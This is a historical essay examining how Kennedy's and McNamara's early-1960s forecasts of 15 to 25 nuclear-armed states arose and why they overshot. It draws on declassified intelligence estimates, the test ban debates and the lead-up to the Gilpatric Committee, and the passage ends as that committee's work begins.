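# Kennedy's Nuclear Proliferation Forecasts and the Gilpatric Committee: Did the Warnings Prevent What They Predicted?

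## What did Kennedy predict, and what happened instead?

In the early 1960s the American government expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. In January 1965 a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, told President Lyndon Johnson that the world was close to losing control of the spread. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968.

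The expected wave of new nuclear states never came. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states. This could mean that governments heeded the warning in time or that the forecast was bad.

### The forecasts of 1960 and 1963

In the third televised debate of the 1960 campaign, on 13 October, Kennedy said there were indications, "because of new inventions", that ten, fifteen or twenty nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of the next presidential term in 1964. In the transcript, Kennedy's *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York and Los Angeles* (1960), he names only one of these nations, "Red China", and does not identify the inventions. A likely candidate is the gas centrifuge, a compact machine for making bomb-grade uranium. Kennedy used the figure to attack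 the Eisenhower administration, complaining that fewer than a hundred people in the whole federal government were working on disarmament. Nixon disputed the charge of idleness but did not dispute the number.

In the autumn of 1960, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had the bomb. By the end of 1964, China had become the fifth nuclear state, as Kennedy predicted, but no other country had joined them.

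Kennedy made his more famous forecast at a press conference on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty after years of failed talks in Geneva. He replied that he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be ten nuclear-armed states instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (official transcript, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He went on to say that he saw "the possibility in the 1970's" of a president facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". The numbers came partly from a secret memorandum that his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him the month before.

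People tend to leave out the words "unless we are successful" when they retell this. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (2012), a short piece by the retired American general Robert Gard, replaces them with an ellipsis. The omission matters because those words made Kennedy's forecast conditional. He was predicting what would happen without a test ban, since that was what the reporter had asked about. He did not repeat the condition when he got to twenty-five, but that figure was part of the same answer and the same argument, so it seems fair to apply the condition there too.

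The condition was partly met. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Gard explains that underground tests stayed legal because the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its soil. The treaty was weaker than the ban with inspections Kennedy had hoped for in March, when the two sides were still haggling over whether there should be seven inspections a year or three. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, was underground, as the treaty allowed.

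There is also a gap in the reasoning that linked Kennedy's forecast to the test ban, because a ban makes a new arsenal harder to trust and improve, but not impossible to build. Kennedy pictured a newcomer testing ten or fifteen times and ending up with a weapon that was crude by superpower standards but still two or three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On that assumption, banning tests would hold back the bomb. But Israel has a nuclear arsenal and has never announced a test.

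Kennedy's wording also makes it harder to judge how wrong he was. In 1963 he said "may" and "possibility" and gave no odds, so strictly speaking no outcome could have refuted him, but he clearly took the number seriously, since he said it haunted him. In 1960 he had said more firmly that the nations "will have" a "capacity", which could mean a finished bomb or only the means to make one.

Kennedy was already concerned about proliferation before 1963. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003), a collection of his statements, includes a September 1961 speech to the United Nations in which he proposed to stop the production of bomb material and to prohibit the transfer of control over nuclear weapons to states that did not own them. The second proposal is close to the first article of the NPT. He had therefore proposed some of the remedy a year and a half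 before the forecast that supposedly prompted it.

### Who had the bomb, and when

The table compares Kennedy's figures with the outcome. The dates are based mainly on the first-test years given by Kristensen and Korda. Israel has no test year, so its date comes from an essay in the magazine Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, a specialist in nuclear policy, who dates Israel's first bomb to 1967.

| Date | Kennedy's figure | Nuclear-armed states | Number |
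|---|---|---|---|
| March 1963 | 4 (his count at the time) | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, France | 4 |
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 (said in 1960) | The same four, and China | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | The same five, and Israel | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | The same six, and arguably India | 6 or 7 |
| December 2026 | None | United States, Russia, United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel | 9 |

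Kennedy's forecast for 1975 was between two and three times too high. That ratio understates the error, because the forecast total included four states that already had the bomb when he spoke. He was predicting eleven to sixteen new nuclear states in twelve years, and there were two or three.

Several entries require judgment. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and someone who counts only countries that have tested one would leave Israel out and list five nuclear states for 1970. Almost nobody counts this way today. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads.

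India is harder to classify. In 1974 it set off what its government called a "peaceful nuclear explosive", supposedly useful for work such as digging and mining. Such a device relies on the same physics as a bomb, and the 1974 explosion is usually counted as India's first nuclear test. But India had no significant arsenal in 1975 and did not test again until 1998. Counting it as a nuclear-armed state in 1975 makes Kennedy's forecast slightly more accurate.

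South Africa built six nuclear weapons but is not in the table because it built them after 1975 and dismantled them around the end of the Cold War, between the last two rows. The table also omits Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine because they had not built the weapons they held, and Moscow kept control of their use. These weapons were left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and the three governments gave them up within a few years in exchange for economic and security assistance.

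Even if we add South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to today's nine nuclear states, the total is thirteen in more than eighty years, still fewer than the lowest number Kennedy gave for 1975.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 American bombs sit at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly Britain. The non-nuclear hosts do not count as nuclear-armed because the United States keeps custody of the bombs.

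In the early 1960s the United States was promoting a plan that would have blurred this line. The Multilateral Force (MLF) was to be a nuclear fleet that NATO allies, including West Germany, would own and crew together. Kennedy took a question about it before the one on testing, at the same press conference where he warned against the spread of nuclear weapons. He reported progress on the plan, described it as a response to a need the Europeans had raised, and said the United States did not consider it essential to its own security. Whether the United States could give allies a share in a nuclear fleet while opposing the spread of nuclear weapons became one of the main quarrels of the next three years.

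### What a state needs in order to build one

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the explosive material. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain the very fast chain reaction that a bomb requires, and the two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs little of either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as its rule of thumb for one bomb.

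The uranium route is called enrichment. Natural uranium is less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. A weapon typically needs uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235. Because the two isotopes are chemically the same, an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, and their masses differ by barely more than one percent, so the process takes thousands of repeated steps. In 1960 this required enormous factories that used huge amounts of electricity, though centrifuges later reduced both the size of the plants and the power they needed.

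Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state that wants it needs a reactor. There, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers must then dissolve the intensely radioactive used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

A civilian nuclear program brings a state closer to a bomb even if nobody in its government is considering one. Any uranium-fueled power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, and a large one makes about 200 kilograms a year, locked inside the spent fuel. Enriching uranium for power stations, to perhaps four or five percent, takes well over half the work of enriching it to 90 percent for weapons. The program also trains chemists and engineers whom a weapons program would need. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. From the 1950s the United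 States itself spread civilian nuclear technology abroad under a program called Atoms for Peace, so the forecasters of 1963 saw reactors multiplying around the world, partly at American expense.

To turn a device that explodes into a usable weapon, a state must also make it small and sturdy enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. The state then needs delivery systems, which are aircraft or missiles that can reach the target and survive an attack long enough to be used. For a country without an advanced aerospace industry, these can cost more than the bomb.

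All of this concerns capability, or what a state could build. Much of the argument over the forecasts depends on the difference between capability and intention, or what a government wants or has decided to build. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote that so far no country physically able to make its own atomic weapons had resisted doing so. Robichaud quotes the remark in Asterisk as typical of its time. If Healey was right, anyone can forecast the spread of the bomb without considering intention, by listing the countries with enough industry and estimating when each will be ready.

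Robichaud also estimates that about two dozen countries today keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge, which is close to Kennedy's twenty-five. If "a nuclear capacity" is read as loosely as possible, the number in the 1960 forecast was about right, but the date was decades too early. The 1963 forecast can't be read that way, because it was about states that "have these weapons".

### Inspections and the treaty

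Under the IAEA's safeguards for civilian programs, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors verify that the quantities add up and that nobody has diverted any to weapons. The basic agreement has a weakness, because inspectors see only what the state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program, and the agency drew up a stricter set of rules, the Additional Protocol. Acceptance is voluntary, and 140 states have accepted it, according to Asterisk.

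Under the NPT, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the states with weapons promise not to hand them over and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Of the four other nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. This pattern is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, since a government that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out.

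Nine countries still had nuclear weapons on 1 December 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), but the number may not stay at nine. In November, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of military attack, though it affirmed its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Meanwhile, members of its parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

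### The puzzle

Kennedy's forecast for 1975 was too high by a factor of two or more, and such overestimates were common. In *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Moeed Yusuf reviewed six decades of predictions by intelligence agencies and outside experts. He found that most were too pessimistic, especially those by outside experts, and that nuclear weapons consistently spread more slowly than most experts had expected.

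The forecasts could have failed to come true for at least two reasons. The forecasters may have wrongly assumed that governments with reactors and physicists would want bombs, and so counted a dozen that nobody was ever going to make. Or they may have been right about where the world was heading, and their warning led Washington, Moscow and others to change course, in which case it may have been among the most useful forecasts anyone has made. There would have been six or seven nuclear-armed states in 1975 either way, so we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

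## Where did the figure of fifteen to twenty-five come from?

*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) gives the usual explanation, that Kennedy took the figure from McNamara's secret memorandum of 12 February 1963, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement". But McNamara's numbers were smaller than Kennedy's. He expected that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, which would make twelve with the four that already had them. He thought many more might follow once the weapons got cheaper, but in Lavoy's account he did not say how many.

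Five weeks later Kennedy spoke of ten nuclear-armed states by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The lower estimate fits the memorandum well enough, since steady growth from ten in 1970 to fifteen in 1975 would give thirteen in 1973. The figures of twenty and twenty-five must have come from somewhere else, or from Kennedy's own interpretation of "many more".

The figure of twenty may come from an earlier paper by McNamara, which he presented to Kennedy at a meeting on disarmament at the end of July 1962. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy* records his estimate that sixteen states would join the existing four nuclear powers within ten years, making twenty in all. An index of papers for that meeting includes one with the same title as the February memorandum, so the February version was probably a revision. McNamara had halved his estimate in about six months,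 and Kennedy may have remembered the first version better. This is only a guess, because Kennedy had already used the figure of twenty in the 1960 debate.

Twenty-five is harder to explain. McNamara's memorandum listed nineteen countries in a table, including France. If all of them had built a bomb, there would have been twenty-two nuclear powers, counting the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. South Africa, which was among McNamara's eight but not in his table, would have made it twenty-three.

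### McNamara's table

For most of the countries, McNamara estimated how many years it would take to conduct a first test, to build a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and to build a warhead for an intermediate-range missile. In the last column, he rated how much each country wanted a bomb. The table below has ten rows from the version Lavoy reproduces, plus one for South Africa. It also marks the eight countries McNamara named as possible new nuclear-armed states and the eight the intelligence agencies named four months later.

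| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | In McNamara's eight | In the agencies' eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Yes | Yes |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Yes | Yes |
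| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No | Yes |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No | Yes |
| Australia | Unclear | Low | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Not in the table | Not in the table | Yes | No |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No | No |

McNamara rated motivation as low or very low in ten of his nineteen countries. He rated it moderate or higher in only five: France, China, Israel, West Germany and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic). He marked it as unclear in Sweden and in three Soviet allies that Moscow would not allow to build a bomb anyway.

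The countries that could test soonest were not much more interested. Apart from France, which had tested in 1960, McNamara thought eight countries could reach a first test within six years. He rated the interest of four of them (Canada, Italy, India and Japan) as low or very low. Canada was closer to a test than any country except China, but was among the least interested. Only China, Israel and West Germany had both the ability and at least a moderate desire to build a bomb. Together with the four states that already had the bomb, they would make seven.

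This count may be too low. McNamara noted that motivation in India and Japan depended on China, which he expected to test within about a year, so two of his four low ratings might not have lasted long. Adding India and Japan raises the total to nine, and adding Sweden raises it to ten, Kennedy's figure for 1970. The table therefore gives some support to that part of his forecast if one assumes that every doubtful country acquired nuclear weapons, but it gives no support to his figure of fifteen.

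The column of years is also easy to misread. The intelligence agencies' own table of June 1963 gave the same figures as McNamara's for seven countries, and it counted the years from a government's decision to build a bomb. The heading in Lavoy's version gives only the "Estimated Number of Years Before" a first test and leaves out the decision. Anyone who took that literally would have expected a Canadian bomb by 1965.

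### Two lists of eight

The agencies' table comes from the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (NIE 4-63), a National Intelligence Estimate, which is a formal judgment agreed among the US intelligence agencies. They issued it on 28 June 1963, three months after Kennedy's press conference. They concluded that eight countries besides France had the "physical and financial resources" to develop nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them within ten years.

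Lavoy worked from a copy in which the censors had removed the countries' names, and he reasonably but wrongly presumed that they were the same eight McNamara had listed. Six countries are on both lists, but the agencies also included Canada and Italy, while McNamara included Australia and South Africa. The CIA restored most of the country sections in a later release, which the National Security Archive (2005), a group that publishes declassified documents, posted online. In 2026 the CIA released the estimate again with fewer deletions, and this version includes part of the discussion of Israel.

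McNamara's list does not match his own table, though the agencies' list does. Excluding France, the table puts exactly the agencies' eight countries less than ten years from a first test. McNamara's list leaves out two of these and includes Australia, whose timing he marked as unclear, and South Africa, which is not in the table. At the July 1962 meeting, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, had reviewed the prospects of China, Sweden, India, Japan, Australia and South Africa, and all six were among McNamara's eight the following February. Someone seems to have updated the table but kept most of the old list.

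The agencies went through their eight countries and found few governments that wanted a bomb. They believed that only China had started a weapons program. They expected Israel to try to produce a weapon within several years "unless deterred by outside pressure". Canada had chosen not to build a bomb. They judged Italy highly unlikely to go beyond its civilian program unless national sentiment changed radically, and Japan unlikely to start a weapons program within the decade. They saw little chance of an Indian program while Jawaharlal Nehru remained prime minister, and doubted that a Chinese test alone would change that. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons, and the agencies saw no sign that it planned to do so. They could not tell what Sweden would do.

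The agencies' overall judgment was that "there will not be widespread proliferation of nuclear weapons" over the next ten years. They named eight countries that could build a bomb and expected about two of them to try, which would have brought the total to six in 1973, and that turned out to be right. Yusuf writes that the estimate repeated McNamara's forecast. It did repeat his number, eight, but the agencies meant something much less alarming by it.

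Still, they expected civilian programs to leave several countries able to build a weapon quickly, and they warned of a possible "rapid increase" in nuclear-armed states if the existing restraints failed. The restraints they had in mind were cost, opposition at home or abroad, and the lack of a strong reason to build a weapon, any of which could change in less time than it takes to build a reactor.

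### What a bomb would cost

The agencies estimated that a minimal program would cost $140–180 million up to the first detonation and $20–30 million a year after that. It would produce one or two small plutonium bombs a year, which existing aircraft could deliver. About half the initial cost was for research facilities, and the rest was for obtaining the plutonium and designing and making the weapon. According to the National Security Archive, $180 million was equivalent to a little under $1 billion in 2005 dollars.

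A government that wanted more than a token force would have to pay far more. A program for 15 to 30 bombs a year would cost $600–700 million before the first test. France had spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear program by the end of 1962, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes, and still had no operational force. The agencies expected the French strike force, including aircraft and submarines, to take 40 to 60 percent of the country's defense budget by the late 1960s. They thought those costs, and the expense of keeping the weapons up to date, would discourage most other European governments, which would see little use in a token force against the Soviet Union. A token force would be more useful to Israel because its likely targets were close and poorly defended.

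McNamara claimed that nuclear weapons might later become two to five times cheaper to acquire, which would have cut the cost of the minimal program to between $28 million and $90 million. He expected many more nuclear-armed states after 1973 because, at that price, even quite small countries could have afforded a few bombs.

Costs had not fallen much until then. In September 1961 the agencies had estimated that the same one or two bombs a year would require an initial investment of $150–175 million, almost the same as in 1963. In that estimate, which survives as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, they expected no technical breakthrough in the next several years that would make a bomb much cheaper or simpler. Their example of a possible breakthrough was the gas centrifuge, which would also be easier to hide than existing enrichment plants.

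In the July 1962 discussion, McNamara's department expected bombs to become cheaper by a different route, which depended on the United States and the Soviet Union continuing to test and improve their weapons. One possibility, hoped for or feared, was a bomb that worked by fusion alone. It would need no enriched uranium or plutonium, so a new nuclear state could skip the hardest part of making a bomb. If superpower testing produced the design, other countries might eventually copy it.

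By this argument, a test ban could slow proliferation even in countries that refused to sign it, because the superpowers would stop inventing cheaper bombs. This is a cleverer case for the ban than Kennedy's public one, which was that newcomers would need to test. But the record of the meeting includes no explanation of how other countries would have obtained the designs. A test ban also wouldn't have stopped engineers from perfecting the centrifuge, which they could do without nuclear tests.

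### The earlier counts

American intelligence agencies had been making such lists for six years. They produced their first full estimate of the subject in June 1957, when three states had the bomb and officials spoke of the "fourth country problem". The agencies judged that up to ten countries had the potential to make a few weapons. They were nearly certain that an increasing number would have them within a decade, and they gave Japan an even chance of building one. They did not know that France had already made the basic decisions behind its bomb.

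In 1958 the agencies wrote an estimate twice as long and dropped the blanket prediction, though they became more worried about what would happen if the weapons did spread. That October the US Intelligence Board, which approved the estimates, reviewed the new estimate. According to the National Security Archive, the board thought the sources on French plans were not good enough and asked for more reporting from embassies, the military and the CIA. Nothing in the Archive's description suggests that the board asked whether the estimate exaggerated the danger.

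At the American embassy in Stockholm, the economics counselor thought the 1958 estimate had overstated Sweden's nuclear potential, while the army attaché broadly agreed with it. Both men lived in the country and could talk to Swedish officials, so more reporting might have settled little. The Swedish government itself had not decided what to do, and even perfect access to its plans would not have given the agencies an answer.

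France was the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon, in February 1960, and the "fourth country" problem then became the "Nth country" problem. According to Yusuf's summary of the September 1960 estimate, the intelligence agencies added Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Australia and Belgium to the countries that might become able to build a bomb, and moved Canada into the same group. They thought none of these countries wanted one. The list had grown because civilian technology was spreading, while the number of governments known to be seeking weapons had barely changed.

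A year later the agencies tabulated fourteen non-communist countries by uranium supply, nuclear research, nuclear power and industry. They believed that only France, and possibly Israel, had decided to build a bomb. They judged seven of the fourteen unlikely to start a program in the next few years. All fourteen reappear in McNamara's 1963 table, along with Brazil, China and three Soviet allies.

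In 1960 the National Planning Association, a private research group, published a longer list in a study of the Nth country problem by three scientists, William Davidon, Marvin Kalkstein and Christoph Hohenemser. They used measures of industry and technology to work out which countries could build a bomb. According to Yusuf, they found twelve that could each make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. A second tier of eight countries lacked trained people, and a third tier of six lacked money. In an update the next year, they argued that all of these countries could deliver a bomb by air in some rudimentary way, so any country with a bomb would automatically have a usable weapon. In their 1961 estimate, the intelligence agencies also thought that the fourteen countries they examined could probably find some aircraft to carry a first bomb, but that Canada and most of the European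 countries would need advanced long-range systems to threaten even the nearest important targets in the Soviet Union.

The first tier included France. Adding the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gives fifteen, the middle figure in Kennedy's debate answer that October, and the five-year horizon is close to the four years he gave. The three tiers together contain twenty-six countries, so this is the only one of these counts large enough to produce the figure of twenty-five. Kennedy cited no source in the debate, and the match may be a coincidence, but numbers of this size were in circulation well before McNamara wrote to Kennedy. The list that Yusuf gives does not include Israel.

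C. P. Snow, the English novelist and former physicist, went further than the planners. In December 1960 he told a meeting of American scientists that without an agreement on tests, China and several other states would have a stock of nuclear bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty. Kennedy's 1963 forecast also depended on whether governments reached a test ban.

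There were calmer public assessments too. In 1962, the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox published a book that listed ten countries, the date by which each could build a bomb, and what each seemed to want. They listed only China and West Germany as leaning toward nuclear weapons, and noted that the Germans wanted an arrangement with their allies. Beaton and Maddox agreed that many countries could build a bomb, but thought the right incentives could keep most of them from doing so. Their table is much like McNamara's, and it was on sale a year before Kennedy's press conference.

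### How "could" became "may"

Reactors, uranium mines and steelworks are hard to hide, and governments often boast about them. A cabinet's private intentions are harder for analysts to discover, and often the cabinet has none. So every estimate from 1957 onward started with a list of countries that had the means to build nuclear weapons, and the list grew as civilian nuclear power spread.

The analysts then worked out how long each country would need if it decided to go ahead. This was sensible for planners, who wanted to know how much warning they would have. But without the words "after a decision", the estimate becomes a prediction. In the official record of the July 1962 meeting, McNamara estimates that sixteen states "would be added" to the four. That wording may be the note-taker's and not McNamara's, and the next sentence of the record does mention the time that would pass after a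 decision.

The figure of sixteen may itself have been a count of states capable of building a bomb. McNamara's 1963 table has exactly sixteen countries if we leave out France and the two he placed more than ten years from a bomb, Egypt and Brazil. The sixteen include Norway, Belgium and Poland. This could be a coincidence, since the 1962 paper evidently covered South Africa and the later table does not. If it isn't, the most alarming official number Kennedy received was a count of all the countries with some prospect of building a bomb, whether or not they wanted one.

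By February 1963 McNamara had restored the question of motive in a separate column, but Kennedy left it out again. Yusuf points out that the president's public statement gave no indication of the difference between countries that wanted a bomb and countries that merely could have one, and he thinks this heightened the alarm among outside experts. Kennedy could hardly have disclosed the column, which was secret and rated West Germany, an ally he was trying to reassure, as more interested in the bomb than Italy or Japan. But he could have said that most of the countries he was counting showed little sign of wanting nuclear weapons.

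The word "may" was also ambiguous. When Kennedy said that fifteen or twenty-five nations "may have these weapons", he could have meant that they would be able to acquire them if they chose, which was close to what his advisers had told him. Most listeners would have taken him to mean that they were reasonably likely to do so, especially as he said the prospect haunted him.

### A number for the test ban

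As its title indicates, McNamara's memorandum compared a future with a test ban to one without. According to Lavoy, McNamara argued that a ban was necessary to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small but would not be enough on its own. The memorandum reached Kennedy while U.S. officials were arguing over how much to concede to the Soviet Union to get a treaty.

Four days later, on 16 February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) argued against concessions. Their main worry was cheating, because they believed the Soviet Union could carry out underground tests too small for American instruments to detect. They wanted 12 to 20 inspections a year, while the administration's negotiators seemed ready to settle for five or six. They also wanted any treaty to allow tests too small to detect, partly because such tests might lead to very cheap weapons and even to the pure fusion bomb. McNamara's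 department had treated that kind of progress as a cause of proliferation, but the Chiefs counted it among the benefits of continued testing. They knew about the other countries as well, since a table of particular countries' nuclear capabilities was attached to their paper, according to the State Department's list of documents for February 1963.

Supporters of a treaty could use a forecast of proliferation to explain the danger of not signing one. A senator or newspaper reader could immediately grasp the threat of fifteen or twenty-five nuclear-armed states, whereas the Chiefs' detailed case against signing involved seismic magnitudes and inspection quotas. Kennedy needed the Senate's support. At the July 1962 meeting, he had acknowledged that he could not take a treaty to the Senate that summer, and his arms control director had warned that moving too fast would lose its approval.

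According to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control advocacy group, Kennedy had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1956 and believed a ban would prevent other countries from getting the bomb. He therefore supported a ban before he had the figure. This is a reason to treat the figure with care, because someone who already wants a treaty has little reason to ask whether Norway belongs on the list. But he could still have been right about the risk, and none of this shows that he invented it to sell the treaty.

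The intelligence agencies gave only qualified support to the idea that a test ban would keep the number down. In NIE 4-63 they judged that a comprehensive ban would seriously limit any non-nuclear country that signed it. But they expected that China would reject it, that France would almost certainly stay out until it had a thermonuclear warhead, and that Israel might sign once it had tested. In July 1963 the CIA told the Joint Chiefs that even a limited ban would discourage countries other than these three from acquiring nuclear weapons. After the treaty was signed, a committee of atomic intelligence specialists doubted that the extra cost of testing underground would deter a government determined to acquire them. McNamara, by contrast, had told the Senate that the cost of a weapons program would "increase sharply" for countries that signed.

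So the governments most likely to build a bomb were the least likely to accept the ban, though it could still have influenced undecided governments. The agencies thought that if nuclear weapons continued to spread and the great powers made no progress toward a test ban or disarmament, the Swedish government would face growing pressure at home to decide whether to build a bomb, a decision it kept putting off. In 1961 they had said that pessimism about disarmament might weaken opposition to a bomb in both Sweden and India. The agencies therefore saw a link between the treaty and the number of nuclear-armed states, but only for one or two countries, which was too few to account for ten or fifteen.

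## What did the Gilpatric Committee conclude, and why?

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American intelligence agencies had followed the program for years but misjudged the bomb's timing and material. In late August they judged that China would probably not test before the end of the year, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014), a collection of declassified papers. They expected a plutonium bomb and doubted that China had enough plutonium. The bomb contained highly enriched uranium, and weeks after the test the agencies still could not work out where China had got it.

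Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, predicted China's nuclear test better than the CIA did. According to Burr in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, Whiting reasoned that the Chinese would put up a 325-foot test tower only if they meant to use it soon. He also took seriously a report that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October. He persuaded the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to announce in late September that a test was near. Whiting had looked for signs of China's intentions, while the CIA's technical experts estimated its capabilities and, this time, underestimated them.

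Officials disagreed about how much China's bomb mattered. On the day of the test, the State Department's planners wrote that the bomb would not change the real balance of military power in East Asia. Nine days earlier, a Pentagon office had written that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Most of East Asia stayed calm. Taiwan's government alone reacted with something like panic, and it wanted to attack the mainland before the Chinese arsenal grew.

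At a meeting of an interagency committee on 27 October, its chairman, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, reported that Rusk was disappointed that the world had condemned China so little for its nuclear test. According to the minutes attached to Thompson's *Next Meeting of the Committee* (1964), someone pointed out that the administration was partly to blame. It had played down the test in advance to prevent panic, which also made people less likely to be outraged.

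The same officials discussed India and Japan. Spurgeon Keeny, of the White House staff, said both countries wanted to show off a technological achievement of their own, not necessarily a military one, to offset China's. A general mentioned a report that the head of the Soviet navy had told the Indians they should get nuclear weapons. The group considered whether the United States should promise to protect India, perhaps jointly with the Soviet Union, but agreed that for the moment no country needed further assurances, except possibly Taiwan.

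### Should friendly countries have the bomb?

Some American officials had considered helping India carry out its own nuclear explosion. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's head of policy planning, sent Rusk a memorandum on how to blunt the psychological effect of a Chinese test (National Security Archive, *Anticipatory Action Pending Chinese Communist Demonstration of Nuclear Capability*, 1995). McGhee recommended quiet talks with the chairman of India's atomic energy commission, although he expected Pakistan to react "most adversely". Rusk refused, saying he was "not convinced we should depart from our stated policy" of opposing new national arsenals (Unredacted, *China's Nuclear Test no. 6*, 2010).

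Three years later, Rusk was no longer convinced of the policy either. At a meeting in November 1964, Burr relates, he doubted that the United States should always oppose other countries getting nuclear weapons. He could imagine situations in which it might be desirable for Japan or India to have them, and he asked why it should always be the United States that "would have to use nuclear weapons against Red China". McNamara answered that neither country was ever likely to have a suitable deterrent.

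Rusk's question was serious. If the United States wanted India to go without nuclear weapons while its enemy China had them, someone else had to deter China, and the obvious candidate was the United States. McNamara's answer addressed only whether an Indian bomb would work against China, but an arsenal too weak to deter China could still frighten Pakistan.

Michael Krepon, an arms control scholar, describes a cleaner division in Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009). He writes that the State Department had been urging the White House to arm allies such as West Germany and Japan, perhaps even India, while the Pentagon and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) opposed it. This seems too simple. In 1963 Robert Johnson, the State Department's main expert on the Chinese bomb, had recommended reassuring Asian governments so that they would not build their own, and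 Thompson's committee was taking a similar approach. The doubts were Rusk's, though they carried considerable weight because he was secretary of state.

China may partly explain why Rusk changed his mind. In December 1963 he had told the Canadian foreign minister that American interest in a formal non-proliferation agreement was "95%" because of China. Once China had tested a bomb, an agreement could no longer keep it from getting one, and Rusk needed another reason to support an agreement.

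On 4 November, William Foster, the director of ACDA, sent Rusk a paper he had written, *Program to Limit the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1964), as a basis for the study that Gilpatric was about to begin. Foster argued that the Chinese test would increase the pressure on other governments to build a bomb, that their regional rivals would then feel forced to copy them, and that if the United States did not put up barriers now, it would probably be unable to do so later. He proposed action in seven areas and gave the highest priority to a comprehensive test ban and a non-proliferation treaty. He would no longer make Chinese membership a condition of either. He most wanted India and Sweden in the treaty, and he thought Washington needed Moscow's cooperation mainly to bring them in, since he considered the Soviet Union unlikely to give bombs away in any case.

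Foster's paper also argued that anyone who wanted the Multilateral Force (MLF) to work should want the treaty. Supporters of the MLF worried that a treaty would get in its way, because the Soviet government saw the joint fleet as a path to a German bomb. But the fleet was meant to satisfy West Germany with a share in a joint force, and Foster argued that this would fail if India, Israel, Japan or Sweden acquired nuclear weapons of its own, because the Germans would start to see their share as second-class status.

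Foster sounded much calmer about particular countries. He saw no sign that Sweden was changing its policy of putting off a decision. Some Japanese conservatives had demanded a bomb, but he warned against leaping to conclusions, since most Japanese abhorred anything to do with the military use of nuclear power. He thought three or four more states could decide to build a bomb, confident that they were able to do so.

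### The committee and its papers

President Johnson announced the committee on 1 November 1964, two days before the presidential election. A White House release, summarized with Johnson (1965), *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee*, gave its official task as studying the problems posed by an increase in the number of nations "capable of building nuclear weapons". This wording presupposed an increase, specifically in the number of nations able to build the weapons.

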